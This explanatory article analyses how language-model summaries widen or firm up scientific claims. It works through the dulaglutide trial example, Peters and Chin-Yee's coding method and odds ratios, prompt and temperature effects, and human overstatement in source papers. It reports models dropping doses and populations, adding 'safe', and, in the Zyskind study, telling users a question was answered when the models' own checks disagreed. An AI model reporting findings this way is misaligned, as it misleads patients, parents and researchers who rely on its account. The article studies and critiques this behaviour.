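# Overgeneralization in AI summaries of research

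## What a research claim covers and how a summary can widen it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often state scientific findings more broadly than the papers they summarize. Researchers call this overgeneralization. It matters because scientists, doctors, students and reporters now use LLMs to find out what papers contain without reading them. A summary can overgeneralize without inventing a result. It can name the right drug and disease but leave out the dose, the comparison group, the length of the study or the kind of patient, so that a result about some people under some conditions reads as a result about everyone.

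*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries with their source texts. One of its examples comes from a trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection that lowers blood sugar. The trial found that dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. It had no effect on their body-mass index. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients.

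The summary omits the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the BMI result. Without the doses, the claim covers any dose, including the adult maximum of 4.5 mg. Without the placebo, "effective" could mean better than nothing or better than metformin. Without the 26 weeks, the claimed benefit has no time limit. The BMI result never limited the claim about blood sugar, but without it, a reader who associates this class of drugs with weight loss could easily assume the wrong result.

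LLaMA also added the word "safe", though the abstract's conclusion does not mention safety. Elsewhere, the abstract reports more gastrointestinal side effects with dulaglutide than with placebo, and a safety profile consistent with the one in adults. "Safe" leaves out the comparison with adults.

### Scope, certainty and generics

The scope of a claim is the population, treatment or method, comparison, outcome, setting and time it covers. Its certainty is how strongly the writer asserts it. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers certainty, such as "may" or "the study suggests". *SciZoom* (2026), a dataset of machine-learning papers, includes a count of ten standard hedges, among them "might", "possibly", "appear" and "likely". Their frequency in abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after LLMs came into wide use. This is evidence about certainty, but it doesn't show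 whether the claims also became broader, because scope and certainty can change separately. For example, "this drug may help all adults" is hedged but much broader than the unhedged claim "this drug helped these 200 patients".

An LLM summary can hedge a claim while also broadening it. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the original study found that patients who took aspirin after hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, the study "suggests" that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary adds a hedge but omits the 90-day period and the restriction to osteoarthritis patients. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that such hedged claims are still a problem, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim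 for lack of evidence.

Human writers do the same. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of fathers who talked to their adolescent children about weight. The study found a correlation with dieting and unhealthy weight control. The popular report changed "fathers" to "parents" and "adolescents" to "kids", and turned the correlation into a causal claim softened by "could". Wührl and colleagues therefore had people label certainty and generality as separate tasks. The two still overlap somewhat. The paper counts "mainly observed for" as an expression of uncertainty, though "mainly" also limits how many cases a finding covers. Readers don't fully separate them either. In a survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), respondents judged hedged conclusions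 to be less credible and to apply less widely.

LLaMA's dulaglutide sentence is what linguists and philosophers call a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A generic doesn't specify how many members of the category have the property, and the share of exceptions people accept varies oddly from one generic to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates this with examples. "Ravens are black" remains true despite a few albino ravens. Most people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, but reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are.

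In science, a generic statement often reports an average. In *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, Lemeire points out that the studies behind the paper title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared a mean estimate with the true level. They did not establish how likely any one American is to overestimate. Medical claims can have the same limitation. In the dulaglutide trial, 51% of the treated youths got their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-run blood sugar, below 7%, compared with 14% of those on placebo. So "dulaglutide is effective" fairly describes the difference between the groups, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular teenager will reach that target.

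Changing the tense can also widen a claim. A past-tense result describes a sample, and restating it in the present tense extends it to people outside the sample. One paper reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote in its summary that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. Researchers who studied the design of official letters and notices wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic, turned this into advice that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". Peters and Chin-Yee classify this as a broader generalization, and there is a good case for that even though no population or dose has changed. A recommendation applies to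 future cases and implies a comparison with other options, including ones the study never tested. It also depends on costs and side effects, which a study of one outcome may not have measured. The phrase "treatment option" in the dulaglutide summary is already partly a recommendation.

### Two yardsticks

Whether LLaMA made a mistake about dulaglutide depends on the standard used. A claim is faithful to the source if it matches the source text, even if the source is wrong. A claim is warranted by the evidence if the data and stated assumptions support it, even if the source doesn't make it. An overgeneralization is a claim broader in scope than the chosen standard allows, so critics who use the word have to say which standard they mean. Peters and Chin-Yee used the source text as their standard and did not assess whether the papers' own generalizations were justified. They reasoned that someone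 who asks only for a summary of a text should get one with the same scope as the text.

LLaMA's sentence fails that standard because it is unfaithful to the abstract, but the evidence largely supports it. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for dulaglutide, revised in March 2026, describes the drug's safety and effectiveness for glycaemic control as established in patients aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes. It cites this same trial of 154 patients in support. I would not give the model much credit for being largely right, though.

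The FDA had the full trial data and years of adult trials, while LLaMA was given only an abstract. Readers can't tell from the summary whether its broader claim happens to be correct.

The support is also limited. The FDA does not consider dulaglutide's safety and effectiveness established in children under 10, caps the paediatric dose at 1.5 mg, and rules the drug out for anyone with a personal or family history of medullary thyroid carcinoma, a rare cancer. A summary that recommended dulaglutide for "children with type 2 diabetes" would include eight-year-olds, so it would be neither faithful nor warranted.

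A summary can also be faithful to a paper and still make an unwarranted claim. According to Peters and colleagues, earlier surveys of the literature found that many scientists use generics for results from small, unrepresentative samples. Suppose a psychologist tests 40 students at one university and concludes that "people remember faces better than names". A model that repeats this sentence summarizes the paper correctly but passes on a claim the data don't support, so checking the summary against the source text would not reveal the problem.

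The American Diabetes Association's *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, a notice about the same dulaglutide trial, meets both standards. Its headline is overexcited in tone, but one sentence of about 45 words includes the doses, placebo, background treatments, 26-week timeframe and BMI result, and the next describes the drug's safety as consistent with its profile in adults.

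### How this differs from an invented fact

Most research on errors in AI summaries has concerned hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from outside the document, from intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in it. They had several systems, all much weaker than current models, summarize a news article about the politician Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London. One system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" and another wrote "Zac Goldwin".

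Anyone can catch the false name "Zac Goldwin" by searching the article for it. The same search is little help with LLaMA's dulaglutide sentence, because nearly every content word in it has a counterpart in the abstract. The error comes mostly from what the sentence leaves out. In Maynez and colleagues' terms, it is closest to an intrinsic hallucination, and Peters and Chin-Yee call overgeneralization "a subtle form of 'hallucination'".

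Removing words from a claim can make it stronger, as a test from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. If tigers are on the front lawn, then animals are on the front lawn, but it does not follow from tigers being striped that animals are striped. The same distinction applies to trial results. If dulaglutide lowered blood sugar in some youths at 1.5 mg over 26 weeks, then it lowered blood sugar in some youths, and the shorter sentence is true but less informative. Removing the dose and duration from a generic, a statement like "tigers are striped", produces a claim about all the doses and durations that the longer sentence excluded, which the trial does not establish.

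Invented material can also meet one of the two standards and fail the other. One of the systems in the Goldsmith example added that the election was in 2016, which was true but absent from the article. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They found no consensus on whether a summary may contain one, but favoured allowing it where it improves the summary. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise accepts that such additions could improve summaries. However, more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in the study by Maynez and colleagues were wrong, which is a reason to check a model's additions before allowing them.

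### What a summary has to leave out

No summary can keep everything. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) describes the task as "a lossy semantic compression depending on background knowledge". Readers need that background knowledge to fill in the details of scope that a summary omits. A diabetes specialist who reads "dulaglutide" can supply the usual doses from memory, but a parent cannot, so the parent loses more information when a summary leaves the doses out.

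*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) examined what is lost when GPT-4 rewrites medical abstracts in plain language. GPT-4 rewrote 104 abstracts of randomized trials, and trained annotators wrote questions that a patient might want answered and that the plain version left open. Of the 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 26% concerned deletions and 74% concerned oversimplification, where the information survives in a form too vague to keep its meaning. One trial tested arm-cranking exercise combined with muscle stimulation (EMS) of the lower limbs. The original abstract reported better function of the lining of an artery in the arm. GPT-4 wrote that the training could "improve arm function", which is a different and much larger benefit. The plain version also omitted that the abstract covered both single sessions and long-term training.

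About 42% of the pairs traced back to the methods part of the abstract and only 3.5% to the conclusion. Trienes and colleagues attribute this to the technical language of methods sections, but those sections also contain many of a study's limits. In the dulaglutide abstract, the age range (10 to 17) and the requirement of a BMI above the 85th percentile appear only in the methods, while the conclusion refers only to "youths".

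So omitting a detail is not in itself a fault. A summary can leave out the trial's registration number and sponsor without changing what the finding covers, but leaving out "through 26 weeks" does change it.

### When a broader claim is useful

Research is meant to support some conclusions beyond the people studied. The dulaglutide trial included 154 youths, and it matters to doctors because it can inform how they treat other patients. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizations, when the evidence supports them, are an essential part of how science learns from samples, and that members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. Generics can also make complex material easier to follow.

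The FDA's extension of dulaglutide's approval from adults to patients aged 10 and over is an example of a defensible widening. Archdeacon (2022) gave the agency's reasons in *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action*. The drug had clearly worked in the trial, and analyses by sex, age and race did not suggest different effects. Side effects resembled those in adults, apart from somewhat more reactions at the injection site. Animal studies had made it unlikely that the drug would meaningfully hasten puberty. However, young patients had about 37% less of the drug in their bodies than adults on the same dose, and nobody could explain why. Archdeacon judged that the clinical results stood without an explanation.

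The evidence supported extending the claim to a broader population, but not to a broader range of doses. Adults could already take 3.0 and 4.5 mg, but the FDA still required a separate trial of those doses in patients aged 10 to 17. LLaMA's sentence does not make this distinction.

The opposite error, undergeneralization, is a claim narrower than its source supports, and it is less common. When given a plain request, the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested narrowed a conclusion in 2 to 5 of every 100 summaries and widened one far more often. Undergeneralization is not rare among human writers. Wührl and colleagues found that the reported claim was narrower than the paper's in 28.5% of news reports and 16.5% of tweets, and broader in 42.5% and 67.4%, respectively.

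Undergeneralizing can also harm readers. Suppose the parent of a 15-year-old with type 2 diabetes asks a model whether dulaglutide works at that age, and the reply is only that it lowered blood sugar in 154 trial participants. This is faithful to the abstract but narrower than the evidence allows, and it could leave the parent thinking the question is still open. One remedy that Peters and Chin-Yee propose, making models summarize results in the past tense, would prevent many overgeneralizations but would also produce more replies like this one.

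## Experiments that compare AI summaries with their source papers

Researchers were finding faults in automatic summaries of medical evidence before chatbots became popular. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites two of the earlier studies. Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that neural network summaries of several clinical trials at once were fluent but often factually wrong. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that LLM summaries of medical evidence could misstate how certain the evidence was, or overgeneralize by leaving out a detail such as the subtype of a disease.

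Van Veen and colleagues (2024), whom Peters and Chin-Yee quote, judged the best LLM summaries of clinical text preferable to human ones in completeness and correctness. But fluent text can look complete when it isn't. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists listed "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of the summaries they suspected an AI had written. Finding a missing limitation requires comparing the summary with its source, which Peters and Chin-Yee did on a large scale.

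### How the 2025 experiment worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent from each of eight journals, working back from December 2023. Four were general medical journals (the *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), and four, including *Nature* and *Science*, publish across disciplines. They also took 100 full-length reports of clinical studies from the medical journals. Each report had a matching summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the full-length reports.

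The researchers chose four of the ten models in January 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

The researchers used some models through an API, a connection for programmers that lets them set the temperature, and others through the ordinary chat window. Higher temperatures make the text more random, while at 0 the model almost always picks its most probable next word. The researchers collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.7 or through chat windows, whose settings the companies don't fully disclose.

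There were three main prompts. The first was a plain request for a summary. The second added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research on other tasks. The third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders then read every source and summary, looking for generics, present-tense claims, and recommendations in the statements of results. They classed a text's conclusion as "generalized" if it had at least one of these features and "restricted" if it had none. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the coders could apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules identify claims that are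 really broader.

### Results by model

The 100 medical abstracts allow the fairest comparison because all ten models summarized them. The coders found a generalized conclusion in 20 of the original abstracts. The table gives the number they found in each model's 100 summaries. A dash means the researchers did not report results for that prompt and model.

| Model | Access | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
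|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | API | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | API | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | Chat | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Chat | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | API | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Chat | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculate two scores from such counts. The "overall" score is the number of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the number of abstracts with them. With the plain prompt, LLaMA 3.3 had 89 such summaries and 20 such abstracts, for an overall score of 69. The "specific" score is the number of pairs in which the abstract was restricted but the summary was generalized. LLaMA 3.3 had 71 of these. Its overall score is two lower because two other pairs had a generalized abstract and a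 restricted summary.

The overall score is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On the full set of 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. Its overall score is therefore close to zero, although 23 of its summaries fell into a different category from their source.

The paper reports that no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, and it recommends Claude for summarizing science. But its counts for the newer Claude models weaken the case for that recommendation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the claims of 22 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

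The regression behind the paper's conclusion probably did not detect this because the researchers used five of the six newer models only through chat windows, which makes the effect of the model hard to separate from the effect of the chat window. ChatGPT-4.5 has the same problem. The paper lists it among six models whose summaries were significantly broader than the abstracts, although its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold the researchers set for that analysis. It still broadened 26 abstracts and narrowed only 5. For the chat models, the paired counts are the better guide. They show that Claude stayed closer to its sources than ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3 did, but not that it avoided overgeneralizing.

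### Odds ratios and probabilities

The paper's most striking figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. It reports that generalized conclusions were "39 times" more likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries than in the abstracts. The probability can't be 39 times higher, since 39 times the abstracts' rate of 20% is 780%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had generalized conclusions 89% of the time, so the odds were 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. The medical abstracts had them 20% of the time, so the odds were 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 32. The reported odds ratio of 39 comes from a regression that also uses the other prompts, adjusts for temperature and gives each abstract its own baseline. The ratio of the two probabilities, 89% to 20%, is only about 4.5.

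In the comparison with human experts, the odds ratio was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), and how many times as often the models generalized again depends on the human rate. If 20% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, about 55% of the models' summaries would have them, or 2.7 times as many. If the human figure were 50%, the models' figure would be 83%, or 1.7 times as many.

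News coverage treated the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, an announcement from Peters's own institution, Utrecht University, put the figure at nearly five times. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities, so both reports overstate the gap, though it is still large.

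### What the coding picks up

Some cases counted as overgeneralization are hard to see as errors. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery was associated with a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer and of death from cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded" that bariatric surgery "is associated" with these lower rates. The summary kept the population, comparison and outcomes, and still described an association rather than a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee list it as a shift to a generic, although only the tense changed, from past to present.

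Other coded cases are more serious. One abstract reported an association between each additional healthy factor and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women with a history of gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". That is a causal claim, and a woman with that history could reasonably act on it. The coding scheme has no category for causation, so the paper presents this example as a change of tense, like a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet merely changed "was frequent" to "is common".

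The counts suggest that changes of tense account for most of the score. The paper breaks down the older models' results by feature. In all eight combinations of model and prompt that it reports, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of changes from past to present tense. For example, both counts are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain prompt and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. The narrowing errors match in the same way. These figures are identical in Peters and Chin-Yee's preprint and the published version, so the match is not a preprint error that the journal corrected.

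The same table lists 51 summaries in which GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic, but a total of only 41 specific overgeneralizations for that model. The total therefore cannot include every summary with a new feature, which helps to explain the earlier oddity.

The way the categories are defined most likely explains this. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are, so a text with either one nearly always contains a present-tense claim. In effect, a text counts as "generalized" if it contains at least one present-tense statement of a result. If an abstract already has a present-tense claim and a model adds a generic to the summary, the pair doesn't count towards the total because the abstract was already generalized.

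If this is right, the three features are not independent signs of a broader claim, and a summary could drop most of a study's limits and still score well. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes" omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, but it would probably count as restricted because it is in the past tense. The past-tense remedy that Peters and Chin-Yee propose would lower the score almost automatically, even if the missing details were not restored.

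The published percentages are not estimates of how often a model omits a population, dose or time limit. The true rate could be lower, because some of the counted summaries only changed the tense, or higher, because past-tense summaries with missing limits were not counted. The percentages are also not rates of factual error. Utrecht University reported that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but that figure describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries of medical abstracts under the accuracy prompt, and nobody checked whether the conclusions were inaccurate.

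The dependence on tense also explains why the increase in generalized conclusions was mostly medical. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized. These included 20 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and the other two multidisciplinary journals, so few of the multidisciplinary abstracts were left for the models to broaden. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries contained 33 more generalized conclusions than the abstracts did, and 30 of the 33 were medical. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole increase of 14 was medical. Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results. They were therefore partly measuring the effect of rewriting text from journals with a strict house style into ordinary prose.

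### Whether newer models were worse

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, but the evidence for a general trend is weaker than it first appears. They tested the newer models only on the medical abstracts, which left the most room to broaden a claim, but reported the older models' specific scores for all 200 abstracts. GPT-4 Turbo's specific score of 20.5% therefore isn't comparable with ChatGPT-4o's 48%. On the medical abstracts alone, with the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score was 30 points and ChatGPT-4o's was 45.

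On that basis, the order is mixed. ChatGPT-4.5 (overall score 21) and DeepSeek (26) both did better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. Most of the apparent decline comes from ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3, and DeepSeek when it received one of the longer prompts.

The researchers also accessed the models in different ways, which complicates the results. They used the older models on the medical abstracts through an API, at a known temperature, and most of the newer ones through chat windows, where a company can add its own instructions. In their regression on abstracts, chat windows did not differ significantly from an API at temperature 0.7, but their results for full articles suggest a difference. Through the API, GPT-4 Turbo's odds of a generalized conclusion were 2.8 times those of the articles. ChatGPT-4 ran on the same model, but in three rounds of testing through the chat window, its odds were between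 4.5 and 9 times those of the articles.

The cleanest comparison is between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3. The researchers gave both versions the same medical abstracts with the same plain prompt, through an API at temperature 0.7, and the number of generalized summaries rose from 51 with the older version to 89 with the newer one. That is good evidence that LLaMA got worse by this measure, but one family of models can't establish a trend for the whole industry.

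### Comparison with human summaries

The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* is the most informative part of the experiment because it compares AI and expert summaries of the same articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds that a model's summary contained such conclusions were 6.7 times those for the articles and 4.85 times those for the experts' summaries. Summarizing a medical article evidently doesn't require broadening its conclusions, at least as the coders measured it.

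The figure of 4.85 is an average over six batches of 100 summaries, four of them from GPT-4 Turbo or the version of ChatGPT that ran on it. The average depends heavily on which models were included. Compared with the experts, the odds were about 2 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA models.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. Its writers know the field and write for readers who also know it. University press officers have more reason to exaggerate, and their summaries might have been no better than the models'. Length could also matter. One present-tense claim is enough for a text to count as "generalized", so a longer summary has more chances to contain one, and the analysis does not adjust for length.

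More recent work also finds human writers ahead, though on different qualities. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents, one of them science news. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of the pairings. The human summaries scored better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored better on coherence. The study did not measure scope. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have favoured models because they asked only which summary people preferred overall, which lets smooth writing make up for missing content.

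### Prompts and temperature

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the plain request (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). This result surprised Peters and Chin-Yee most. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference on average.

The size of the backfire varied widely by model. The paper describes an increase of up to 15 percentage points, citing ChatGPT-4o, but its figures show that DeepSeek went from 46 generalized summaries to 87. GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 50 to 56, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24.

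Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with how people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more, but say this remains untested. A more mundane possibility is that a request for accuracy may lead to a longer, more detailed answer, with more sentences in which a present-tense claim could appear.

In Utrecht University's announcement, Peters warns that people may expect a more reliable summary when they ask a chatbot to avoid inaccuracies, but that the findings suggest "the exact opposite". This overstates the result, because the experiment tested only one wording of the instruction, and one of the models did better with it.

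A later study of changes in certainty, rather than scope, found that careful instructions helped. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including LLaMA 3.3, to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as newspaper copy. Another model judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. With no special instructions, certainty changed in about 51% of paraphrases and 64% of news versions. When the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the figures fell to about 40% and 42%.

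Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it when the prompt didn't tell them to preserve it. Adding that instruction made increases and decreases about equally common, although the certainty of roughly four in ten sentences still changed. A prompt that names the exact property to preserve may work better than a general request for accuracy, but it won't make individual summaries reliable.

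The two studies also disagree about temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 19%. They therefore advise users who can change the setting to choose 0 when the stakes are high. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 made distortions of certainty 9% to 20% more common, depending on the model, and that most of the additional distortions increased certainty. The largest increase was in LLaMA 3.3, which both teams tested.

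Both findings could be correct, because a low temperature might keep a model closer to the tense of its source while making its wording more assertive. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. Until someone measures scope and certainty in the same summaries, a temperature of 0 is not a safe general remedy.

### What a summary is for

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychology writer Matt Grawitsch accepts that the models loosened the wording of their sources but doubts that this is an error. Abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, researchers interpret their results, connect them to other work and explain why they matter, and they often generalize far more freely than the models did. Readers expect a summary to do some of this too. On this view, the experiment misclassifies a difference between genres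 as a bias and cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from an exaggeration.

This is partly right, because the experiment measures faithfulness to the source's wording, and the bariatric surgery example shows that a summary can fail the test without misleading anyone. *MedConclusion* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the point about genres. The researchers removed the conclusions from biomedical abstracts and asked models to write either a conclusion or a summary from the remaining text. An AI judge then compared the output with the original conclusion. GPT-5.4's summaries scored almost as high as its conclusions for similarity in meaning (72 against 73 out of 100), but much lower for agreement on numbers (66 against 88).

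Li and colleagues infer that the summaries included different numbers and different limits on scope, but caution that these differences don't make the summaries unsupported. A model that departs from a paper's conclusion may be responding to the word "summary" in the request.

Doctors don't always want a summary to follow its source strictly. The reviewers in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* did not want summaries to repeat mistakes from the source, or to include doses that researchers had studied but regulators had not approved. They also valued added caution, such as a remark that it was too early to draw a definitive conclusion. They wanted an expert's judgement about the evidence rather than looser wording.

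Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated some of this objection, arguing that when someone simply asks for a summary, it should keep the scope of the original. Peters told Live Science that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until you notice that it has changed the meaning of the research. In later work, Peters and colleagues add that even when many studies support a result, a generic statement of it can mislead readers by hiding how much individuals vary.

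Their data support a stronger reply to Grawitsch, who describes the comparisons with abstracts and with *Journal Watch* but not the one with full articles, which include discussion sections. The models' summaries made broader claims than those articles too. The human experts, who were also writing summaries, mostly did not broaden the claims. Grawitsch anticipates this last point by calling *Journal Watch* a narrow genre for clinicians. That is partly fair, but students and patients need to be told a finding's limits more than clinicians do.

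The objection also leaves out that someone who reads a sweeping sentence in a discussion section has the methods and results a few pages away, while someone who reads only a chatbot's summary does not. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether a reader can recover what a summary left out matters more than how much it left out. This is a better test than tense. A reader can still tell from DeepSeek's sentence on bariatric surgery who the patients were and what the surgery was compared with, but a parent could not work out the dose from LLaMA 3.3's sentence on dulaglutide.

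### Evidence on newer models

Newer versions have superseded all ten models in the 2025 experiment, so its scores don't describe current models. Grawitsch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and a test on one article is weak evidence. The larger studies of newer models use different measures from the 2025 experiment, so they can show whether similar problems persist but not how the scores have changed.

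In a test closer to ordinary summarizing, Belem and colleagues had models summarize, paraphrase or simplify 500 whole abstracts from the social and life sciences. Depending on the model, 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched with the original changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21% of claims and LLaMA 3.3 of 12%, the opposite of what the 2025 results for Claude and LLaMA would suggest. The advice to prefer Claude may therefore not apply to a newer Claude model or to a different kind of error. These figures are provisional because the researchers had not yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgements as thoroughly as their method for single sentences.

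Larger models were not consistently better or worse. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did so in 46% of cases and its smallest version in 44%.

The most recent evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied various research questions. One question was whether a model could use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what private information they would share in conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. That paper had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history, so GPT-6 Sol had extended the findings to a situation they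 didn't cover.

The models often overstated how much of a question a cited paper had answered. On questions taken from newly accepted conference papers, they wrote 43 times that a cited paper had answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of those statements were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check the cited papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong statements.

Zyskind also gives better evidence than the 2025 experiment that a model can be more capable without reporting more plainly. It compared 22 models, giving each the same papers for each question. The more capable models were better at judging whether a question was still open, but they also had a larger gap between that judgement and what they told the user in an ordinary answer (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81). The answers were about novelty and weren't summaries, so the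 result doesn't confirm that newer models write broader summaries. It does suggest that when a current model overstates a paper, misunderstanding is often not the cause, and that a separate check against the source could catch many of the errors.

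## Overstatement already present in the source papers

In their 2025 experiment, Peters and Chin-Yee judged AI summaries against the papers' own wording, so they could not show how often the papers claim more than their data support. Other researchers have examined the papers themselves and found that broad claims are common.

### Broad claims in psychology and medicine

*Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016, looking for generics in the titles, abstracts and the short lists of highlights that some journals print. At least one generic appeared in 89% of the articles, and 73% did not mention the participants' race. Callanan illustrated the problem to UC Santa Cruz (2019) by contrasting a report of how a group of five-year-olds behaved in one experiment with a description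 of how children of that age behave in general. The use of generics did not correlate with sample size, so authors apparently did not reserve them for their best evidence.

Some psychological results hold for nearly everyone, so the 89% is not an error rate. A mismatch between the sample and the conclusion is a better sign of overstatement. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) cites a review by Rad and colleagues (2018) of 223 articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. About 94% of the studies sampled only people in Western countries, yet 76% had conclusions that went beyond that population.

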